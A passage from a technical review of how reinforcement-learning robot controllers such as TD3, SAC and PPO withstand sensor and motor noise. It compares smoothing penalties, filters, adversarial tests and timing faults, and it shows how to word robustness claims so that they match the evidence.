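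*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* studied why noise disrupts learning. The experiments used SAC agents trained for a million steps on three DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with Gaussian noise on either the observations or the actions and five seeds per setting. The paper also cites a finding by Glossop and colleagues that, on cart-pole, policies trained with observation noise did worse at every test noise level than policies trained without it.

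Even the best policy without memory gets less reward from noisy observations than from exact ones. Noise can also disrupt learning, because the critic's update uses both the current and the next observation, and both contain errors. On the running quadruped, with observation noise of only σ = 0.05, SAC's Q-values diverged and training never recovered.

Neural networks also gradually lose their ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. The plasticity study measured this ability by adding random offsets to the critic's current outputs, training the network for a fixed number of steps to fit the new values, and recording the share of the error it removed. On the quadruped, most runs that never improved on a random policy had lost almost all of this ability, and higher noise increased the number of such runs. The loss was greatest early in training, when the stored data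 come from poor policies.

One remedy is to reset all the networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the stored data. Agents with resets had higher combined scores than plain SAC at every noise level, and their advantage grew with observation noise. But the scores are relative to the best method at each level, so they don't show how much each method's return fell as noise increased. On the humanoid walking task at σ = 0.05, resets made no clear difference. On the easier walker running task, moderate noise helped preserve plasticity. Resets therefore repair some of the damage that noise does to learning, but they can't restore the information lost to noise.

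Adversarial training, which uses worst-case errors instead of random ones, is a separate technique.

### Penalties on changes in the action

A second approach is to train without noise and penalize the policy for changing its action too much. CAPS adds two such penalties to the training objective. One compares the actions in consecutive states, and the other compares the action in a state with the action in a randomly shifted copy of that state. The second penalty directly limits the policy's sensitivity, but it weakens the policy's reactions to state changes in every direction, including the reactions it needs to keep its balance.

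Ahn and colleagues keep only the penalty on consecutive states in their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), and increase its weight in a straight line during training:

loss = ordinary policy loss + (n/N) · λ · average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖².

Here n is the number of training steps so far, N the total number, λ the final weight, and μ the deterministic or mean action.

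The penalty has no noise term, but it can still reduce sensitivity to noise. Suppose two different states, u and v, can both lead to state s′. The penalty pulls μ(u) and μ(v) toward μ(s′), and so toward each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the penalty. This follows because, for a fixed s′, the penalty equals the variance of the actions that lead there plus the squared distance between their mean and μ(s′), while the average squared difference between two independent draws of these actions is twice the variance.

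If neighbouring states often share possible next states, the penalty makes the policy choose similar actions in those neighbouring states, which it needs to do to withstand sensor noise. This overlap comes partly from the policy's randomness during training. Ahn and colleagues tested PPO and SAC, which both learn stochastic policies, so the effect could be weaker for TD3, which learns a deterministic one.

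They also tested the policies under noise, using ten training seeds. At their highest noise level, each observation entry receives a uniform error of up to half its standard deviation in clean runs. The table below splits the gains over the unmodified algorithm at that level into the gain in clean runs and the ratio of retained fractions.

| | Clean gain | Ratio of retained fractions | Noisy gain |
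|---|---|---|---|
| CATS, SAC on Hopper | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| CATS, SAC on Walker2d | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| CATS, PPO on Hopper | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| CATS, PPO on Walker2d | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.47 |
| CAPS, SAC on Hopper | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| CAPS, SAC on Walker2d | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| CAPS, PPO on Hopper | 0.92 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| CAPS, PPO on Walker2d | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.45 |

CATS retained a larger share of its return under noise than the unmodified algorithm in all four comparisons, and its return without noise was also higher. CAPS made PPO, but not SAC, more tolerant of noise. CATS has the best direct evidence of any remedy here, but its 95% interval is clearly separate from the baseline's only for SAC on Hopper, where the returns were 1,846 ± 262 for CATS and 1,114 ± 161 for the baseline. Ahn and colleagues tuned the weight of CATS for these experiments but ran CAPS with settings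 from earlier work, which may have favoured CATS.

Increasing the penalty gradually also protects the clean return. On Ant, ordinary SAC had a clean return of 3,656, compared with 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, 3,129 with half the penalty throughout, and 4,251 with the gradual increase. A strong penalty early in training probably keeps the policy from discovering fast gaits, while one applied later smooths a gait that already works.

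To protect the return, *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) computes separate training gradients for the return objective and the smoothness penalty. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the smoothness gradient that opposes the return gradient. The method lowered the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, in all 12 combinations of six tasks and two algorithms (TD3 and SAC). On Hopper with TD3, the score fell from 3.06 to 0.24.

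TD3's return on Hopper and Walker2d still fell. The method protects the critic's estimate of the return, which can be wrong, and its guarantee covers only a single small update with a fixed critic. The comparison measures return and smoothness in the ordinary tasks, so it shows how much smoothing lowers return there but not whether it helps under noise.

### Penalties on the critic

The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so if the critic's peak moves abruptly between neighbouring states, the policy's actions do too. For a policy that sits at the peak, the sensitivity is J = B⁻¹C, so a designer can reduce it by making the critic's slope change less from state to state (a smaller C) or by making the peak sharper (a larger B). Lee and colleagues' method, PAVE, does both with separate penalties, one on changes in the slope and one on flat or upward-curving regions of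 the critic. *POISE* combines the two in one penalty, uᵀB⁻¹u, where u is again the change in slope and absolute values replace negative curvatures. Near a smooth peak, this penalty is about twice the critic value that the robot loses by keeping its old action.

POISE was tested with TD3 on six tasks, with five seeds per task. It improved the smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE, the next best method. Clean return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. On the other four tasks, the interval for the change included zero.

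The changes in return are less certain than they look, because the researchers chose POISE's weight for each task using the same seeds they reported results on. With one weight for all tasks, chosen on other seeds, smoothness improved by a factor of 6.2, but return fell 26% on Hopper and rose only 2% on Ant.

Training five more seeds with the original weights reversed the result for Hopper. POISE earned a return of 3,504, and ordinary TD3 earned 2,692. In the first five runs, ordinary TD3 had averaged 3,595 with very little spread, which was probably luck. Over all ten seeds, POISE's return is 7% higher than ordinary TD3's on Hopper and 5% lower on Walker2d.

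Results for other methods are just as inconsistent. Grad-CAPS, a relative of CAPS, penalizes changes in the rate at which the action changes. With TD3 on Ant, it raised return by 13% in the *POISE* experiments and lowered it by 12% in those of Ko and colleagues, although both used the same protocol with five seeds. Showing that a smoothing method raises or lowers clean return by a tenth therefore takes more seeds than most of these papers use.

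The supplement to *POISE* also tests the trained policies, without retraining, under the same kind of observation noise that Ahn and colleagues used. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently.

| Return at σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 | LunarLander | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 208 → 170 | 3,596 → 3,515 | 4,594 → 4,530 |
| CAPS | 244 → 208 | 2,731 → 2,565 | 5,183 → 5,248 |
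| PAVE | 257 → 184 | 2,847 → 2,412 | 5,507 → 5,496 |
| POISE | 226 → 219 | 3,206 → 3,121 | 4,489 → 4,519 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, ordinary TD3 lost only 1–2% of its return under this noise, so a remedy had almost no loss to recover. Ahn and colleagues tested noise up to σ = 0.5, and most of the losses they found on these two tasks came at 0.2 and above. Tests of POISE would need to include those higher levels to show whether its policies withstand more noise than ordinary TD3's before collapsing.

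On LunarLander, where the noise did matter, POISE lost 3% of its return, ordinary TD3 lost 18%, and PAVE lost 28%. PAVE's policies were much smoother than ordinary TD3's in clean runs, so smoothness there was a poor predictor of the loss under noise.

POISE clearly preserved smoothness under noise. On Hopper at σ = 0.1, its smoothness score was 1.06, compared with 3.56 for ordinary TD3 (lower is smoother). Smoothness matters for a real robot because jittery commands wear out motors, but it is a different benefit from a higher return.

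POISE may make policies more sensitive to action noise. Its penalty falls if the slope changes less, but also if the critic's peak becomes sharper. When the researchers prevented the sharpening, the policies were about as jittery as those of ordinary TD3, so the method depends on it. By the formulas for a single noisy step, a sharper peak reduces the loss from observation noise but increases the loss from action noise, which is ½σ²tr(B). This is only a prediction, because the learned critic's curvature may differ from that of the true return. The published noise test can't confirm or refute it because it covers only observation noise.

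Each TD3 training update also took 2.9 to 5.7 times as long with POISE as without it, depending on the number of motors, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 times for CAPS. The finished policy runs as fast as one trained without POISE.

### Predictable and stable motion

The penalties above act on single steps. Two other methods try to make the whole motion simpler or more stable.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You et al.) adds a reward for trajectories that are easy to predict. Total correlation measures how much shorter the description of a trajectory becomes when all its states and actions are encoded together instead of separately. A steady gait has high total correlation because a few strides predict the rest.

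The exact quantity is intractable, so the method trains two prediction networks. One predicts the next state, in a compressed form that the method also learns, and the other predicts the next action, both from the history so far. The reward for each step then includes a bonus of

α · [ log(q_s / f) + log(q_a / π) ].

Here q_s and q_a are the probabilities that the predictors assign to the actual next state and action, f and π are the probabilities that the state encoder and the policy assign after seeing the current state, and α sets the weight. The second term is large when the history predicts the action about as well as the current reading does. The policy then needs the current reading less, so an error in that reading should do less harm. At the extreme, the robot would repeat a fixed rhythm and ignore its sensors. Observation noise would not affect it, but it could not recover from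 a push.

You et al. built the method on SAC. They report that its policies withstood observation noise, action noise and changed physics better than those trained with ordinary SAC or with RPC and LZ-SAC, two earlier methods that favor simplicity. Policies trained with both the action and state predictors did better under disturbances than those trained with the state predictor alone.

The total-correlation method also raised performance without noise, so its lead under noise may not mean that it lost a smaller share of its return. In the related trajectory-entropy study, almost all of the lead over SAC was already present in the noise-free scores. The total-correlation results are a good reason to try the method on a noisy robot, but they are evidence of lower sensitivity only if the method still leads after each policy's score under noise is divided by its noise-free score.

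Young and Pugeault aim to limit the chaotic growth of small errors. They add a penalty to Dreamer V3's training objective based on an estimate of the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly nearby states separate. The method uses Dreamer V3's learned model of the environment both to estimate this rate and to adjust the policy to reduce it. TD3 has no such model, so a designer would have to add one to use this method.

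If training reduced Dreamer V3's exponent on the walking task from 0.161 to 0.05, an error would take about 22 steps to triple instead of seven, giving the policy much more time to correct it before the robot stumbles.

Young and Pugeault also measured how fast the rewards of two nearby trajectories diverge, which is closer to what a noise test records. This reward exponent was negative on the three simple tasks and positive on the four walking and running tasks, so unstable motion also made the rewards unpredictable on those four. They report that the penalty significantly reduces chaotic motion and makes the policies more resilient to sensor noise. The benefit will probably be clearest in the worst episodes and in the spread between runs, because a chaotic policy can still earn a high average return.

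### Filtering the readings

All the methods described so far require retraining. A filter leaves the policy's weights unchanged and corrects the readings before they reach the policy. It also supplies the memory that an ordinary TD3 policy lacks.

The simplest filter is a running average, for example half the previous estimate plus half the new reading. It removes much of the fresh noise but reacts late when the state really changes. An observer avoids much of this delay by using a model of the robot. It first predicts the next state from its last estimate x̂ and the action a, and then moves part of the way toward the new reading y:

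prediction: x̂⁻ = F x̂ + G a

correction: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (y − x̂⁻).

F and G describe how the state and the action determine the next state. K sets how heavily the observer weights the new reading relative to its prediction, and the best value depends on the relative size of sensor and motor errors.

The table applies both filters to the one-variable controller with gain k = 1. Noise levels are 0.1, as before.

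| Filter | Clean cost | Variance, action noise | Variance, observation noise | Variance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Running average | 1.40 | 0.0140 | 0.0060 | 0.0200 |
| Observer with K = 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.0117 | 0.0045 | 0.0162 |

The running average reduces the loss from observation noise by 40% but increases the loss from action noise by 40%, because the controller reacts more slowly to real disturbances. It therefore gains nothing when both kinds of noise are present. The observer does better on every measure and matches the controller with gain 0.618, the best result that training with this noise could produce. If a noisier sensor later replaces the current one, the designer can lower K without training a new policy.

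The difficult part of using an observer on a walking robot is building an accurate model. A linear model describes small movements around one posture, but the forces on a leg change abruptly when the foot hits the ground. If the model predicts poorly, the observer adds errors of its own. Neither filter automatically removes a constant sensor offset. An observer can correct one only if its model includes the offset as an unknown and other sensors provide enough information to estimate it.

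### Choosing by noise channel

The sensible first step is to measure how the existing policy's performance changes with observation noise and with action noise, testing each separately at levels that match the hardware. Observation noise is the larger problem in most published tests, but action noise may matter more on a robot with good sensors and poor motors.

For observation noise drawn fresh at each step, a filter is the easiest change to try, because the designer can test it on the saved policy in an afternoon. If no adequate model is available, a penalty on action changes with a gradually rising weight is the best-supported choice for SAC and PPO. POISE's LunarLander results with TD3 are promising, but the method still needs testing at noise levels that substantially hurt the baseline. Noise added during training should match the size of the real sensor error, and the designer should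 compare the resulting policy with one trained without noise, both in the clean simulator and at the test noise level.

Filtering doesn't help against action noise, because the readings are already correct, and slowing the robot's response makes it worse at correcting the motors' errors. Reducing the policy's sensitivity can also backfire. In the one-variable system, a controller with gain 0.5 loses a third more to action noise than one with gain 1. Training with the expected action noise is a more natural choice, because the policy still receives the full state. Moderate levels should be safe to train with, since SAC handled them in the plasticity study. Comparing the finished policy with the unmodified baseline at the same noise level can show whether the training improved it.

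If both action and observation noise matter, the designer should rerun both tests after any change. CATS, POISE and PAVE all have published results under observation noise, but a policy that reacts less to its sensors may recover less well from a faulty motor.

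## What a noise test says about reliability

A policy that keeps 98% of its clean return under Gaussian noise is not necessarily reliable, meaning that it will do its job on every run despite the faults it meets. To conclude that it is reliable, we must also assume that no error of the same size does much more harm than a random one, that other faults do no more harm than noise, that a high average return means single runs go well, and that the robot behaves like the simulator. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

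### Random errors and chosen errors

Gaussian noise with the same σ on every entry is equally likely to point in any direction, so it rarely points close to the one that would hurt the policy most. In Walker2d, where the observation has 17 numbers, a random error has about a 1 in 60 chance of pointing within 60 degrees of the most harmful direction and about a 1 in 5 million chance of pointing within 26 degrees of it.

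Near a maximum of Q, observation noise in a single step lowers Q by ½σ² tr(JᵀBJ) on average. A random error on n readings has a typical length of σ√n. An error of that length in the worst direction lowers Q by ½σ²nλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀBJ. With d motors, this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace is at most dλ. The worst error of typical length therefore lowers Q by at least n/d times as much as the average error, which is 3.7 times on Hopper and 20 times on Humanoid.

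The gap between random and worst-case errors is wider away from a maximum, because the slope term gᵀε averages out over random errors, while an error chosen to point down the slope lowers the return at every step. In the *POISE* measurements, ordinary TD3 on the walking robots usually acted far from the critic's peak, so this term probably matters in practice.

The timing of errors also affects how much damage they do. In the one-variable controller x′ = (1 − k)x + ε with gain k = 0.5, motor errors drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 give an average x² of 0.0044. A constant error of 0.1 pushes x to 0.2, so x² is 0.04, nine times as much. At k = 1.5, a constant error does little harm, but an error of 0.1 that changes sign at every step again gives an x² of 0.04. The most harmful sequence depends on the policy, and independent draws almost never produce it.

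Nie and colleagues measured the gap on trained TD3 policies. They limited the error on each motor to 0.15 of the action limit on Ant and 0.2 on the other tasks, and compared two kinds of random error with two kinds of chosen error. One chosen error minimizes an ordinary critic's value at the current step. The other minimizes the value of a special critic, which assumes that the worst error will also follow at every later step:

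y = r + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ).

Here δ is the error and ε its limit on each motor. The table shows the share of clean return that ordinary TD3 kept.

| Error within the same limit | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform up to the limit | 98% | 99% | 68% | 92% |
| Random sign, always at the limit | 84% | 91% | 68% | 79% |
| Chosen with an ordinary critic | 62% | 49% | 35% | 61% |
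| Chosen with the special critic | 13% | 19% | 20% | 30% |

The chosen errors cannot be larger than the errors that are always at the limit, so the fall from 84% to 13% on Ant comes entirely from the chosen errors' direction and timing. The attack only approximates the worst error, because it searches with a learned critic. A better attacker might lower the figures further.

The paper's training method, OA-TD3, is built on the same critic. It trains the policy to maximize a weighted sum of this critic and the ordinary one, and removes the conflicting parts of their gradients. Training on Walker2d took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9. On Ant, OA-TD3 kept 93% of its clean return under uniform random errors, less than ordinary TD3's 98%, although the uncertainty in the clean returns is larger than that difference. Against the strongest attack, OA-TD3 kept 46% and ordinary TD3 kept 13%. A noise test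 scored by retained fraction would not have shown this improvement. On the other three tasks, OA-TD3's retained fraction under that attack was within about seven percentage points of ordinary TD3's.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) had already tested policies against learned opponents. Its method, RARL, alternates between training a policy and training an opponent, which pushes on chosen body parts, such as Hopper's foot, and earns the negative of the policy's reward. To measure robustness, the researchers froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it. On Hopper, the opponent pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air, then worked against gravity and reduced friction when the foot touched the ground, a pattern that random pushes would rarely follow. Policies trained with RARL held up better under these attacks than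 policies trained with a standard algorithm. The result depends on how much force the opponent may use, because a strong enough opponent can stop any robot.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes worst-case sensor error. An adversary replaces the true state s with a nearby reading ν(s). The policy acts on ν(s), while the physics continues from s. This is the observation-noise test, except that the adversary chooses the error instead of drawing it at random.

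The ranking of algorithms can also change once the errors are optimized. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks, with six seeds and 100 episodes per seed. Under simple added errors, SAC and TD3 lost the least return. When an attack used gradients to choose the action errors, SAC's return dropped sharply even when the errors were small. Liu and colleagues warn that the sizes of the simple and optimized errors are not directly comparable, so the two tests can be used to compare how the algorithms rank, but not how much return they lose. They also found that simple errors opposing the policy's action did the most harm on most tasks but raised the return of most algorithms on Ant, so errors that do harm on one robot may not on another.

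Researchers disagree about how much the worst case matters. In *RRLS*, a benchmark of six MuJoCo tasks, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) define robust reinforcement learning as the search for the best worst-case performance. By that definition, an average over random noise does not measure robustness. But they also acknowledge that domain randomization, which trains for the average over many varied simulators, has worked convincingly in applications. An optimized attack is too pessimistic for most robots, because motor faults are not timed to do the most damage. Independent noise is probably too optimistic, because a real fault such as a worn gear may cause errors in the same direction at the same point of every stride.

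### Noise against other faults

The supplement to *POISE* includes two timing tests on the same frozen TD3 policies as its noise test. In the hold test, the motors repeat each action for four steps. On Hopper and Walker2d that is 0.032 seconds, as if the control rate had fallen from 125 to about 31 actions per second. In the delay test, the policy receives every observation one step (0.008 seconds) late. The table gives each method's change in return relative to its own clean return, with five training seeds per method. The noise is uniform, with a maximum size of 0.1 times each reading's standard deviation.

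| Method | Hopper, noise | Hopper, hold | Hopper, delay | Walker2d, noise | Walker2d, hold | Walker2d, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | −2% | −97% | −42% | −1% | −98% | −19% |
| CAPS | −9% | −89% | −43% | 0% | −100% | −11% |
| PAVE | −15% | −81% | −31% | 0% | −97% | −16% |
| POISE | −3% | −42% | +2% | 0% | −34% | −24% |

Ordinary TD3 was hardly affected by the noise but lost almost all of its performance when the motors held each action. All the baselines, including two not shown here, lost between 81% and 100% in this hold test.

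The size of the action error explains part of this. On Hopper, ordinary TD3 changed its action by about 0.95 from one step to the next, measured as the length of the change across all three motors. Action noise of σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17, so an action that is one step old can have an error more than five times as large. The error is also systematic, because the old action always suits a posture the robot has just left. POISE's policies changed their action by 0.24 per step, so an old action was less wrong.

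POISE does better in the hold test partly because its training penalty approximates the critic value that a robot loses by keeping its old action. In the delay test on Walker2d, its performance dropped more than that of ordinary TD3, CAPS and PAVE. A designer who chose a method by the hold test could therefore get a policy that handles a slow sensor worse.

The pattern reverses on LunarLander, where ordinary TD3 lost about a fifth of its clean return under the same noise and none under the hold or the delay. A noise test can underestimate or overestimate the damage from another fault, depending on the task.

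Wibowo and colleagues argue from results like these that a robustness claim should name the part of the time step that changed, when it changed and the specific changes tested, because success under one change is no evidence about the others. Their taxonomy lists five parts that can change: the initial state, the observation mechanism, policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward. It also separates changes between training and use from changes while the policy is running.

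Part of their evidence comes from simulated robot-hand tasks in which the policy sees camera images. The method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate when the colours changed severely and 81% when the camera moved a long way. SGQN lost 64% under the colour change and 43% under the camera move, so PIE-G held up better in the first case and SGQN in the second. The percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the reference scores off published training curves, but the differences are large enough to support this reversal.

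A robustness claim needs to specify the type of error as well as the part of the system it affects. Noisy and delayed readings both affect the policy's observations, but the performance of ordinary TD3 on Hopper fell by 2% with noise and 42% with delay. Calling that policy "robust to observation errors" would be wrong because the claim would also cover delay.

### The average and the single run

A small drop in mean return can hide falls, so a test should also report a tail measure, such as the share of episodes that end in a fall. If noise lowers Hopper's mean return by 2%, and the whole loss comes from falls that happen on average halfway through an episode, then each fall halves that episode's return, and 4% of episodes end in a fall. With 8-second episodes, the robot falls about once every three minutes and fifteen seconds.

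The number of test episodes also matters. A run of 300 episodes without a fall is consistent with a true fall rate of 1% per episode. An hour of hopping contains 450 such episodes, so at that rate the policy has about a 1% chance of lasting the hour, if falls are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the policy has a 90% chance of lasting an hour, the tester needs about 13,000 episodes without a fall.

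Even without falls, a policy with a steady average return can be hard to predict. Trained walkers are often chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically can end up in quite different postures at the same moment. This may not matter for a robot alone in a field, but it does when a person stands next to the robot or another machine has to time its movements to the robot's. The return doesn't measure this unpredictability, and the stability score in *ARCUS-H* was an attempt to capture some of it.

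The average over training seeds has a similar weakness, because a company that trains and installs one policy may get one that is better or worse than average. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and sorted them by return to show how consistently each algorithm trained good policies. On Hopper, the best policies from RARL and the standard algorithm had almost the same clean return (3,590 and 3,614). RARL's clear gains appeared when they compared the sorted policies from worst to best.

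### From the simulator to a robot

To check whether noise tests predict performance on hardware, a tester would test a set of frozen policies under noise in simulation, run the same policies on a physical robot, and compare the two rankings. No published study of this kind has been found. *POISE* leaves hardware to future work, and Nie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation. Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that would transfer to real robots, but they tested transfer by changing the mass and friction in the same simulator.

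One argument for why tolerance to disturbances might carry over to the real robot is that any mistake in the simulator's physics has the same effect as an extra force on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for instance, the difference acts like a force at the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force up to some size would then also withstand every modelling mistake up to that size.

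The argument is much stronger for tests with optimized forces than for noise tests. Extra friction opposes the foot's motion at every contact, whereas independent noise pushes in a new direction at every step and mostly cancels out. RARL's policies tolerated changed mass and friction better than the baseline, which fits the argument, but they had trained against an opponent, not random noise.

The missing study would not need many policies. With ten, a rank correlation between simulated and real performance has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 20, about 0.45. The study would also have to include each policy's clean return in the simulator as a second predictor. If clean return predicts the policies' ranking on the robot as well as the noise test does, the noise test adds nothing for that robot. Until someone runs this comparison, a noise test with levels taken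 from a data sheet is reasonable for screening policies but not for predicting their performance on the robot.

### The case for running the test anyway

The strongest argument for noise tests is that a failed test is informative, even though a passed one is weak evidence. If a policy collapses under errors smaller than those of its own sensors, that is enough to rule it out without trying an optimized attack. Clean return would not have revealed the problem. In the *DR-SAC* comparison, for example, offline policies with equal clean returns differed widely under noise.

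Random noise is also easier to reproduce than an attack. Anyone with the saved policy and the random seeds can draw the same errors. The strength of an optimized attack depends on how well the attacker was trained. A poorly trained attacker would make the policy look robust, and a reader could not easily tell that the attack was weak. Nie and colleagues had to train a special critic for each policy they tested, and each error took 15 to 20 gradient steps to find. They note that training an explicit opponent can take more simulator data than training on the original task.

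Their results also give the defenders some support. By raw return, OA-TD3 was the best of five methods on all four robots under both random errors and the strongest attack, so testing with random errors identified the same best method with less compute. However, OA-TD3 also had the highest clean return on all four, so the clean test would have identified it as well.

The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* lists RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as libraries built for robustness tests, but describes both as less mature than the general robustness libraries in machine learning. With these tools, adding a hold, a delay and a constant sensor offset to a noise test takes little extra work. For most projects, adding them is probably a better use of the next day than testing a finer grid of noise levels.

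### Wording the claim

A claim that matches the evidence includes the robots, the policies, the type and size of the disturbance, and the score. If the tester also ran a harsher test, its result belongs in the same sentence.

| Overclaim | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| "TD3 is robust to motor errors." | "On simulated Ant, TD3 policies kept 98% of their mean clean return under independent uniform errors of up to 0.15 of the action limit, and 13% when an attacker chose the errors within the same limit." |
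| "The policy tolerates imperfect sensors." | "On simulated Hopper, TD3 policies from five training seeds kept 98% of their mean clean return when every reading carried a fresh error of up to 0.1 of its standard deviation. They lost 42% when the readings arrived one step late." |
| "POISE makes controllers reliable when timing is poor." | "On simulated Hopper and Walker2d, POISE lost 42% and 34% of its return when the motors held each action for four steps, and the baselines lost 81% to 100%. With readings one step late on Walker2d, POISE lost 24% and ordinary TD3 lost 19%." |
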